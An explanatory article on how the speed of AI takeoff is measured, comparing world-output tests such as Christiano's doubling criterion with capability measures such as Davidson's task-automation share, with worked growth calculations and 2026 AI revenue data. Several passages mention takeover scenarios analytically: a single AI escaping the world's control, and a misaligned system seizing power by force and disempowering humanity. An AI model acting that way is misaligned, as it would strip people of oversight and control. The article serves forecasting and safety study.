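# Economic output and AI capability as measures of how fast AI takeoff is

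## What AI takeoff is and why its speed matters

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Estimates of how long it will last range from minutes to centuries, partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they measure takeoff differently. Capability measures track how fast AI systems' abilities grow, while output measures track how fast economic production grows. Capabilities and production can grow at different rates, so a takeoff that looks slow by one measure may look fast by the other.

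### Four things to time

Suppose an AI company finishes training a system in January that can do most of an accountant's work. The company keeps the system for its own staff until June, then sells access to it. Accounting firms sign up quickly, but they have to rewrite their procedures and satisfy their insurers, so it takes two more years before they complete noticeably more work per employee. Some time later, the extra work shows up in official statistics. An observer could date the arrival of "AI accounting" to when a system could first do the work, when firms could first use it, when their output rose, or when the increase appeared in the statistics. The first and last of these dates are about three years apart.

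In the RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate the first three of these, calling them capability existence, operational deployment and the onset of societal transformation. They observe that computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the last. So a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with human-level ability across most kinds of work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

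In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labor only in 2116. Sarma and colleagues interpret the second milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Wording probably explains some of the 69-year gap, since they also report that rephrasing a single milestone shifts answers by ten to fifteen years. The forecasts are old by the standards of this field, but the gap is still striking because both come from the same group of researchers.

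### Output, growth and doubling time

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids counting flour twice, once when the miller sells it and again in the price of the bread. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. The economist Robin Hanson put GWP at about $50 trillion a year in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008).

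All the growth rates below are real, meaning they are corrected for price changes so that they measure growth in the amount produced. If the money value of a country's output rises 5 percent while prices rise 2 percent, its real growth is about 2.9 percent (1.05 divided by 1.02 is about 1.029).

If output grows by a constant fraction *g* each year, its doubling time *T* in years satisfies (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2, so *T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

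| Real growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years |
| 4.7% | 15 years |
| 9.1% | 8 years |
| 18.9% | 4 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 41.4% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

The world economy has grown by roughly 3 percent a year in recent decades. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 18.9 percent a year, about six times as fast. Few countries have ever sustained such growth for long, let alone the whole world. Growth doesn't have to be even, though. Output would also double over four successive years of 10, 15, 20 and 32 percent growth, and in that case it would be growing more than three times as fast in the last year as in the first.

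### How the word came to have several meanings

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measures takeoff as the time between a machine reaching roughly human-level intelligence and reaching strong superintelligence, which he defines as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal." A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

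Behind these bands is a simple equation, which the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* (2014) reproduces:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If outside engineers supply constant effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which the system itself supplies most of the effort. After that, optimization power grows with the system's intelligence, and growth becomes exponential, or faster if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise and recalcitrance probably to fall, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

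The summary's author did not find this convincing, because the feedback can stay weak for a long time before crossover. Suppose Google made its search engine 10 percent faster, and Google's staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 percent of its work time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback only starts to matter once a product does a large part of the work that goes into making it. Bostrom's definition does not settle whether AI has reached that point, which is a question about AI research. The definition also does not require AI to have customers. A machine that went from human level to superintelligence inside a locked building would have completed a takeoff in Bostrom's sense before anyone outside had bought anything from it.

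Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article treats the whole economy as the thing that takes off. On the estimates he uses, world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years. The Industrial Revolution cut the doubling time to about 15 years, making growth roughly 60 times faster. The earlier move from hunting to farming had made it about 250 times faster. If another transition followed the pattern, Hanson wrote, the economy would soon double in somewhere between a week and a month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a longer range, about three weeks to three months.) If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would begin to double annually within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations.

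Two past transitions are a weak basis for a forecast, and Hanson himself said it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue. His mechanism matters more here than his numbers. Human labor is the scarce input to nearly everything the economy makes, so machines that could do most mental tasks would let producers add workers far faster than people can raise and educate them. He pointed out that this forecast does not depend on how quickly machine intelligence improves, because large numbers of machines as able as people would be enough. Hanson's economic takeoff could therefore happen without Bostrom's takeoff to superintelligence, and vice versa.

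In the same article, Hanson noted that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 despite enormous technical change, and that no particular technology had much visible effect on it. Technological change can therefore be hard to detect in output data.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano turned the debate towards output with a test that many people have used since. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. By 2018 people were using "slow" and "fast" in many senses. Matthew Barnett's survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) began from his own confusion. When he asked people who argued for a slow or fast takeoff to define the terms precisely, they described something quite different from what he had understood.

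Some of the definitions Barnett collected do not simply measure time. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", or "foom", is about concentration, with a single system quickly becoming too capable for the rest of the world to control. Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky because he expected no one project to outstrip everybody else. People therefore classed his view as "slow", even though he thought GDP might come to double within months. The researcher Tobias Baumann proposed tracking the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems account for, partly because AI will probably pass people in some skills long before others, which makes "human-level" a poor point from which to measure time. Barnett had defended "continuous" takeoff, meaning progress roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress.

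| Definition | What it looks at | Slow, soft or continuous | Fast, hard or discontinuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | One system against the rest of the world | No single system escapes the world's control | One system quickly does |
| Bostrom | Time from human level to strong superintelligence | Decades or centuries | Minutes to days |
| Christiano | World output | A four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling | The first one-year doubling comes without one |
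| Baumann | Share of economic activity due to autonomous AI | The share rises gradually | The share rises abruptly |
| Barnett | Progress against its past trend | Roughly on trend | Well above trend |

Two people could agree on every event in a takeoff and still disagree about whether it was slow. Suppose world output doubles over four years as AI spreads. Then, before output has doubled in any single year, several companies that are roughly level with one another go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence in three months. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, moderate by Bostrom's bands and, provided the companies stay level, soft by Yudkowsky's standard.

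Barnett also allowed for the view that there will be no takeoff, meaning that AI never pushes economic growth very high. This view is about the economy, so it is compatible with superintelligent computers. He suggested growth above 30 percent in one year as a possible threshold for takeoff, which corresponds to a doubling time of 2.6 years.

### Why people expect a slow takeoff to be safer

The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord set out the standard case for why takeoff speed matters in a short essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They argued that AI safety research is hard to direct well in advance because nobody knows what form the dangerous systems will take. A slow takeoff would give researchers time to see these systems and aim their work at them, which might make the work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, as it has with climate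 change, and perhaps lead to hundreds of times as much safety work.

Their other main argument is that a slow takeoff spreads power among many comparable systems, because it gives competitors time to catch up and commercial developers time to license out copies. In a simplified example where a single number measures capability, a company with a three-month lead is ahead by 19 percent if that number doubles every year, and by a factor of about 8,000 if it doubles every week. Only in the second case could one system plausibly overpower all the rest. Where many systems are close together, the existing balance of power has a better chance of surviving, and one system that turns out to be treacherous or defective does less damage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord claimed only that a world of many AI systems had these advantages, and were not sure it would be better overall.

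Speed may also matter because institutions need time to adapt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that adjustment costs rise with the speed of change, as some economists think they did when Chinese imports hit American manufacturing towns. It also suggests that regulators, courts and democratic procedures might fall behind a rapid acceleration in AI, and that political elites might use a temporary gain in power to capture those institutions. These are plausible conjectures more than measured effects. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that, by default, there would be no time for the slow trial and error through which people have usually learned to manage new technology.

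A slow takeoff does not guarantee a good outcome. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, favors slow takeoff, mainly because engineers could experiment with weaker systems before dangerous ones exist and outsiders would have time to rein in a reckless project. The post also gives reasons the extra time might be wasted. People who have lived with increasingly capable AI for years without a catastrophe may dismiss warnings as alarmist. A society that depends on AI will be reluctant to scale it back. And if each step is small, developers may take every one without carefully examining the risk, until the combined danger is as great as that of one large step. Extra time helps if people notice they have it and have institutions able to act.

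Even so, people often infer that if takeoff is not fast, there will be enough time. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the argument that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate and respond. Hanson has made a more specific version of it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes him as saying that a transition of roughly a decade, the length he infers from earlier changes in economic growth, "seems plenty of time" for standard testing of big computer systems to notice problems. The critic could see the trend in Hanson's growth data but not what justified extending it to AI. A second gap in the argument is that testers could have very little time with any one system even if the economic transition took a decade.

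The essay by Cotton-Barratt and Ord has the same ambiguity in its opening definition. They describe takeoff as the time from near-human AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, but in parentheses they give an alternative endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. The benefits they list do not all depend on the same endpoint. The balance between competing AI systems depends on how fast capability grows relative to the gaps between developers. Better-aimed safety research depends on whether researchers have access to advanced systems early enough. Public concern depends on effects that people can see, and here growth in output might help.

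The distinction matters in practice because Cotton-Barratt and Ord also advised safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs, where extra work in advance would matter most. Someone who followed that advice but judged speed by GDP could see output growing at a "slow" pace, conclude that there were years to prepare, and neglect the situation the advice was meant for. Sarma and colleagues argue for tying safety and security measures to capability for a related reason, because a dangerous capability can have serious consequences before it is widely used. Defenders need time between learning of such a capability and attackers being able to use it, and a takeoff that is slow in output terms may not give them that time.

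## Takeoff defined by the doubling of world output

In his February 2018 blog essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff based on doublings of world output. Takeoff counts as slow only if world output goes through a "complete" four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Christiano expected the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, and so on.

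### Why Christiano chose output

Along with the definition, Christiano predicted that takeoff would probably be slow, because people usually build a worse version of something before the good one, and the worse version is already useful. He argued that AI systems would be able to make the economy grow by perhaps 50 percent a year before any could double it in a year, and that the gap would probably last years. Two years of 50 percent growth would multiply output by 2.25, more than the doubling the test requires. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the four-year doubling as an intermediate phase between today's growth and the much faster growth to come.

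Christiano regarded growth in output as a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. It also made the debate easier to settle by observation, since people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on whether the world economy has doubled. The answer mattered for planning because, if he was right, the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already radically changed, where governments were paying attention. His opponents were planning for a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage.

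Yudkowsky rejected the premise that a slightly worse version has a slightly smaller effect. His favorite counterexample was the chimpanzee, which has most of a human's brain machinery but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so a small change could greatly increase that ability. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so he expected them to find such easy gains early. This is a reasonable answer to the analogy, but it doesn't show that usefulness will rise smoothly enough for world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one.

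The word "slow" has caused confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the term, which its author had long assumed meant a takeoff lasting longer in calendar time. Christiano uses it to mean a smooth takeoff, which the author weakly expects to be quicker on average. Christiano once compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster.

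Growth can be fast even in a "slow" takeoff. Suppose output is inversely proportional to the time left before some date, and stands at 100 with six years left. It reaches 300 with two years left, 600 with one year left and 1,200 with six months left. This takeoff counts as slow because output triples over four years before it doubles in one, yet the economy grows twelvefold in five and a half years.

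### How to apply the test

The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, almost every takeoff would count as slow. Suppose output starts at 100, grows 3 percent a year for four years to about 113, and then doubles to 225 in the fifth year. Output more than doubles between the end of the first year and the end of the fifth, from 103 to 225, and that four-year period began three years before the one-year doubling did. But output had grown only 13 percent when the one-year doubling started. Christiano meant "fast" to describe this kind of abrupt change, and the word "complete" in his definition makes it count as fast.

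The condition also means that people can label a takeoff slow or fast only in retrospect. Suppose the first four-year doubling ends on January 1, 2034. An observer cannot call the takeoff slow that day, because a one-year doubling might have begun the previous summer and still be under way. A year later, the observer could rule that out. An observer can call a takeoff fast only after the first one-year doubling finishes. Official output figures take time to arrive, which delays either label further.

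### Historical precedents

Christiano chose the factor of four roughly so that a fast takeoff would be more abrupt than anything on record. The research group AI Impacts tested this in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), using estimates of gross world product from Wikipedia, most of them from a dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, the group calculated how many years output had taken to double, then checked whether any earlier doubling, completed before that one began, had taken at most four times as long.

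It found two apparent exceptions:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC output doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. At the growth rate just before this period, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

The earlier exception coincides with the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution is not an exception, so it was slow by this standard. The three centuries after 1300 were nearly a third exception. Output doubled in that time and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, after which it began a long decline.

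The evidence for both exceptions is poor. The ancient figures appear to combine rough population estimates with an assumption that output per person hardly changed. Christiano described the standard estimates of growth between 5000 BC and AD 1000 as "kind of made-up" in a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo's essay arguing that output is the wrong thing to watch. Christiano trusts figures for single countries more. By his numbers, Britain's population grew 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39 percent from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76 percent from 1700 to 1820, so the acceleration was gradual and began well before the factories.

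Christiano accepted that he had been wrong to think there was no precedent. He suspected that better data would soften the ancient accelerations, but said that a factor of four still wouldn't look very strange. A fast takeoff would then resemble the agricultural revolution, sped up about 10,000 times. Two doubtful cases are little basis for a probability, but they do weaken the argument that the next acceleration will be visible in output beforehand because earlier ones always were.

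### An economy in two parts

The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raised a different difficulty. It divided the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows quickly, it barely affects total output until it is about to become most of the economy. AI could then progress steadily for years, with GDP shooting up only at the end. Christiano replied with a simple calculation, and a slightly fuller version of it shows what determines whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast.

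Assume that AI is a perfect substitute for human labor. World output is then H + A, where H is what people produce and A is what AI produces. Let H grow by 3 percent a year, and let A grow by a constant factor *g*, so that *g* = 3 means that AI output triples every year. A year from now output will be 1.03H + *g*A. A one-year doubling therefore starts when

1.03H + *g*A = 2(H + A), which gives A/H = 0.97/(*g* − 2).

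Four years before that moment, human output was H/1.03⁴, or about 0.888H, and AI output was A/*g*⁴. If *r* stands for the ratio A/H at the moment the one-year doubling starts, output over the preceding four years grew by a factor of

(1 + *r*)/(0.888 + *r*/*g*⁴).

Takeoff is slow if this factor is 2 or more. Growth keeps accelerating, so output could not have grown by a larger factor in any earlier four-year period than in the last one.

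For *g* = 3, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces 97 percent as much as people do. AI produced almost nothing four years earlier, so world output has grown 2.19-fold since then and takeoff is slow. For *g* = 4, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces 48.5 percent as much as people do. World output has grown only 1.67-fold over the previous four years, so takeoff is fast.

| Yearly growth factor of AI output (*g*) | AI output as a share of human output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth in total output over the preceding four years | Label | Time since AI output was 1% of human output |
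|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | 3.13-fold | Slow | 5.9 years |
| 3 | 97% | 2.19-fold | Slow | 4.3 years |
| 3.2 | 81% | 2.02-fold | Slow, narrowly | 3.9 years |
| 4 | 48.5% | 1.67-fold | Fast | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 12% | 1.26-fold | Fast | 1.1 years |

The label changes from slow to fast takeoff when the growth factor *g* exceeds about 3.2. Christiano used round numbers and put the boundary at roughly 3. If *g* is 2 or less, output never doubles in a single year, however large AI becomes.

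The last column of the table gives a better idea of what people would live through. If AI output triples every year, people have a little over four years between AI producing 1 percent as much as they do and the start of the first one-year doubling. If it quadruples, they have a little under three. These two cases get opposite labels, but the quadrupling case is more like the tripling case than like one in which AI output grows tenfold a year and people have 13 months.

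Near the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, the label can depend on when the measured years begin. The calculation above lets a year begin on any date, but official output figures usually cover fixed periods. Suppose AI output quadruples every year, and that in one calendar year people produce 100 and AI produces 40. Total output over six successive years, of which this is the fourth, would be about 92, 97, 107, 140, 263 and 746. The rise from 140 to 263 is slightly less than a doubling, so the first doubling between calendar years is the one from 263 to 746. Output had already nearly tripled over the four years before that, from 92 to 263. A statistician using annual totals would therefore call this takeoff slow, even though it would count as fast if output were measured continuously.

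### What AI companies' revenue suggests about the growth factor

Nobody measures A directly. The closest observable measure is how much customers pay for AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. By his figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a pace that would multiply it by eight in a year.

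*An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, extends the series to August 2026 by adding up the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue, scaled up to a full year). The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

| Period | Growth factor, Todd | Growth factor, You and Bye | Label if AI output always grew at this rate |
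|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2 | 3.1 | Slow, narrowly |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 4.7 | Fast |
| 2026, annualized | 8 (first months) | 7.5 (to August) | Fast |

Taken at face value, the figures moved from the edge of the boundary to far beyond it in two years. However, a securities filing by Anthropic gave a run rate of about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). You and Bye had reported $65 billion for the end of July. Growth over those three months was 2.4-fold at an annual rate, which is on the slow side of the boundary. Axios (2026) relayed a higher July estimate of about $120 billion for the two companies combined, with some 60 percent of it Anthropic's. Using that estimate, the annual rate would be only 1.6-fold.

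Most of Anthropic's growth in those three months seems to have come at the end. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that executives had to reassure investors because growth slowed in the third quarter. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) then described a startling surge within a single month and a warning in the filing that growth might slow sharply.

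Revenue already earned fluctuates less than run rates. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, more than the $16.3 billion that *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports for the first half of the year. OpenAI's revenue was accelerating, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026), so Anthropic's slower quarter does not show that the two companies together had slowed as much. Because the growth factor ranges from 1.6 to 8 depending on the months and the company, it can't establish whether the world is above or below 3.2.

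Even a perfect revenue series would only be a proxy for A. Part of the problem is that companies record revenue differently. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic records everything they pay and OpenAI records only its own share, so as Anthropic's part of the total rises, reported combined revenue grows faster than it would under a single standard. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing 3-4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. Some of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, and some of Anthropic's growth came from taking customers from OpenAI.

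Revenue is also a different kind of measure from output. Businesses buy much of this AI to make something else, and GDP counts those purchases only through the final product, just as it counts the miller's flour only through the bread. The price of AI work can also be far below its value. Todd gives the example of an hour's coding work that costs 30 cents with AI and $30 with a person. If AI work were always worth a hundred times its price, A would be a hundred times larger and the one-year doubling would come years sooner, but the label would stay the same because *g* would not change. The label would change only if the ratio of value to price changed, which is very likely given competition from free models and rapid changes in what AI can do.

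The largest uncertainty is whether today's growth can be used to predict later growth. The outcome in the two-part economy depends on the value of *g* in the last few years before AI output becomes comparable to human output. You and Bye put the whole generative AI market at close to $200 billion a year, around one-thousandth of the world economy. If A started at a thousandth of H and tripled every year, the first one-year doubling would begin in a little over six years. If A grew 7.5-fold a year, it would begin in about two and a half. You and Bye make a similar extrapolation but call it very naive and say it is not a reasonable forecast.

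They think the surge of 2026 may be temporary. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold when ChatGPT appeared, then its growth slowed to threefold a year. AI coding agents may have set off a similar burst when they became good enough in late 2025. Growth would then slow until AI crossed another threshold, perhaps by handling large projects alone or by automating office work outside programming. Growth at companies of this size normally falls to twofold a year, then to 50 percent, and then to 20 or 30 percent. If growth in AI output fell to twofold a year or less and stayed there, there would be no one-year doubling of world output for the test to classify.

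### When people and AI need each other

Human and AI work are often complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, but in the two-part economy an hour of AI work only replaces an hour of human work. A programmer with an AI assistant may produce more than the two would separately, so output is larger than H + A. Christiano expects this to make takeoff significantly slower, because AI raises output while there is still comparatively little AI.

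A standard formula from economics shows how large the effect of complementarity could be. Let output be (√H + √A)², or H + A + 2√(HA), where the last term is the extra output from combining the two. Suppose again that H grows by 3 percent a year and that the amount of AI work, A, quadruples every year. If the two are perfect substitutes, output grows 1.67-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling, so takeoff is fast. With this degree of complementarity, output grows 2.9-fold in those four years, which makes takeoff slow. The boundary between slow and fast takeoff rises from 3.2-fold to about 6.6-fold annual growth in AI work.

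That higher boundary applies to the amount of AI work, but AI companies' revenue may grow at a different rate. Under this formula, if AI earns what it adds at the margin, its earnings at first grow roughly with the square root of the amount of work. A 6.6-fold yearly increase in AI work would then appear as a 2.6-fold increase in earnings. So complementarity raises the boundary for AI work and lowers it for early revenue, and comparing revenue figures with either boundary requires knowing how strongly people and AI depend on each other.

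Christiano gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that one source of complementarity would produce an unambiguously slow takeoff by itself. AI systems can do short tasks before they can do long ones, so for some time people would do the planning over months while AI did the work of hours or days. A commenter in the same discussion argued that complementarity is low enough to ignore, and cited Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does nine-tenths of a job almost instantly and a person still does the rest at the old pace, the job goes only ten times faster. Companies would then have a strong reason to remove the person, and Christiano agrees that the advantages of full automation are a plausible argument for low complementarity.

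He listed other reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the two-part economy implies. Factories, computers and other capital would grow more slowly than the supply of AI workers. AI research needs computers and large experiments, so doubling the researchers doesn't double the results. Twice as many people also can't do the same work in half the time. Rising investment has driven much of AI's growth so far, and investment is harder to keep multiplying once companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

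Other factors have the opposite effect. When Christiano wrote, adding AI systems brought little economic return, but he expected the return eventually to be at least as good as that from adding people. The value of AI would then grow faster than the computing power behind it, and *g* would rise as AI approached human ability. AI systems may also work mainly on improving AI, and progress there could speed up while they were still a negligible part of the world's labor force.

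### The price of AI research

If most AI labor goes into AI research, measuring world output requires putting a value on that research. Christiano considered a few ways to do this. One is to treat human thinking as equally valuable in every field, so that a year of AI research counts the same as a year of accounting. Another is to use actual wages. He expected AI researchers to earn at least 10 times the typical wage, and perhaps 100 times. He also imagined alien accountants assessing what each activity on Earth will eventually turn out to have been worth.

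The wage used to value AI labor can determine whether takeoff counts as fast or slow. Suppose nearly all AI labor does AI research, and the amount of AI labor triples every year until the research starts to speed itself up, then grows tenfold a year. Suppose also that this change comes when AI labor, valued at an ordinary wage, is worth 3 percent of human output. At that wage, output grows only 1.26-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff is fast. If the same labor is valued at 100 times the ordinary wage, AI output is already three times human output when growth accelerates. The first one-year doubling therefore began earlier, while AI output was still tripling each year. Output had grown 2.19-fold in the four years before that doubling, so takeoff is slow.

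Christiano accepted the general point. He thought it fairly likely that some ways of measuring output would show a fast takeoff and other plausible ways a slow one, depending on how they value AI research. He thought it was fair to read his original claim as treating all thinking as equally valuable. He called the alien accountants' valuation the more charitable reading, and thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely under it. The test is therefore less decisive than it first seemed, because two people would have to agree on how to value AI research before they could bet on the outcome, and the prices that statisticians use to compile GDP might not match either person's choice.

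### Christiano's odds

When Christiano wrote *Takeoff Speeds*, he put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at 30 percent. He raised it to 40-50 percent in his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*.

Despite the increase, he still disagreed with Yudkowsky. He wrote that almost all of his probability of a fast takeoff now lay in worlds close to the boundary, where output grows a great deal before the one-year doubling but doesn't quite double in four years. He had once given 10-20 percent to the kind of sudden change that Yudkowsky imagines, but that probability had kept falling and was now below 10 percent. His probability of a fast takeoff could still rise because the definition includes the borderline worlds as well as the sudden changes.

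In his reply he also thought the economic output of "AGI", by which he evidently meant current general-purpose AI, was growing more than 3-fold a year. He later guessed that its revenue was in the billions and growing 2-4-fold. The boundary of 3.2 lies inside that range, so the two-part economy, before any of its complications, would imply roughly the same close-to-even odds.

Christiano thought the biggest question was how large AI revenue would become before AI transformed the world. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend strongly on how one valued speculative investments in AI. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annual revenue run rate of $105 billion, about 1% of $10 trillion.

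## Takeoff defined by what AI systems can do

Researchers have no agreed unit of AI capability. The main measures are the share of the world's mental work that AI could take over, progress through a series of milestones, the length of the tasks AI can complete, and points on an index of test scores.

### The share of work AI could do

In his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson proposed measuring capability in economic terms, as the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. He defined takeoff as beginning at 20 percent and ending at 100 percent, and measured its speed by the number of years in between.

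A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a worker's brain does. It includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak, though not the turning of the wrench. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020:

weight of a task = earnings from that task / earnings from all tasks

If bookkeeping brought in 2 percent of the world's earnings, AI that could do all of it would add two percentage points.

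"Readily" means that it would be profitable for organizations to do the engineering and rearrange their work so that AI can do the task, and that they could finish within a year if they made it a priority. AI that could do a firm's accounts only after the firm had spent five years rebuilding its records would not count. "Automate" means that AI can perform the task and that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI systems must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. Organizations don't have to actually make the change, so a firm that could switch to AI in a year but waits ten does not affect the measure.

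Davidson admits that his starting point of 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5 percent, and at 50 percent AI might already be transforming the world. Automating a fifth of workers' work would still be worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to workers. At the endpoint, AI could replace all human cognitive output, and Davidson thinks it could very likely disempower humanity permanently. Bostrom's takeoff, from human level to superintelligence, starts roughly where Davidson's ends.

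Davidson estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 20 percent of tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess is that training the latter takes 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms), though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If only human investment drove progress, the effective compute in the largest training run would grow about threefold a year, and closing the gap would take eight years. AI would shorten this by helping with research and raising investment. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5. Davidson's own estimate had the same median of about three years but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years.

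The weakness of this measure is that nobody can observe it directly. In 2023 Davidson inferred from the size of the AI market, then $10-100 billion, that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, since 1 percent would be worth about $500 billion a year. By the same arithmetic, the market of nearly $200 billion that You and Bye reported in 2026 would correspond to about 0.4 percent. But sales depend on how many organizations have adopted AI, which this measure is supposed to leave out. The true share could be many times higher, and takeoff as Davidson defines it could begin without anyone being able to tell.

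### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson calls the growth of AI systems' abilities "capabilities takeoff". "Impact takeoff" is the transition from AI significantly affecting the world to AI affecting it about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, for example by making the economy grow ten times as fast. Christiano's test therefore measures impact takeoff.

The difference between them depends on how the delay between a capability and its effects changes:

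impact takeoff = capability takeoff + (delay at the end − delay at the start)

Suppose AI reaches a starting level of capability in 2030 and a final level in 2036, so that the capability takeoff lasts 6 years. If regulation and other obstacles delay the impact of the starting level by 4 years and that of the final level by 20, the impact takeoff runs from 2034 to 2056 and lasts 22 years. If better AI is easier to adopt, so that the delay shrinks from 5 years to 1, the impact takeoff runs from 2035 to 2037 and lasts only 2 years. A constant delay shifts the dates of the impact takeoff without changing its speed.

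In Davidson's extreme case of a shrinking delay, regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy, so it has practically no economic effect until a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) suddenly takes power by force. He thinks impact takeoff is probably the more important of the two but harder to forecast, because more things influence it, including physical equipment. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labor would raise world output only about fourfold if the stock of equipment and the level of technology stayed the same.

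### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides takeoff into milestones, the first of which it defines by what an AI company would prefer to give up:

- **Automated coder:** the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
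- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI is far beyond the best people at virtually everything.

The length of takeoff is the calendar time from one milestone to another, such as from automated coder to superintelligence. A company can reach any of these milestones without selling anything or dismissing anybody. But the milestones are defined by hypothetical choices, so even people inside the company would have to judge whether it had reached one.

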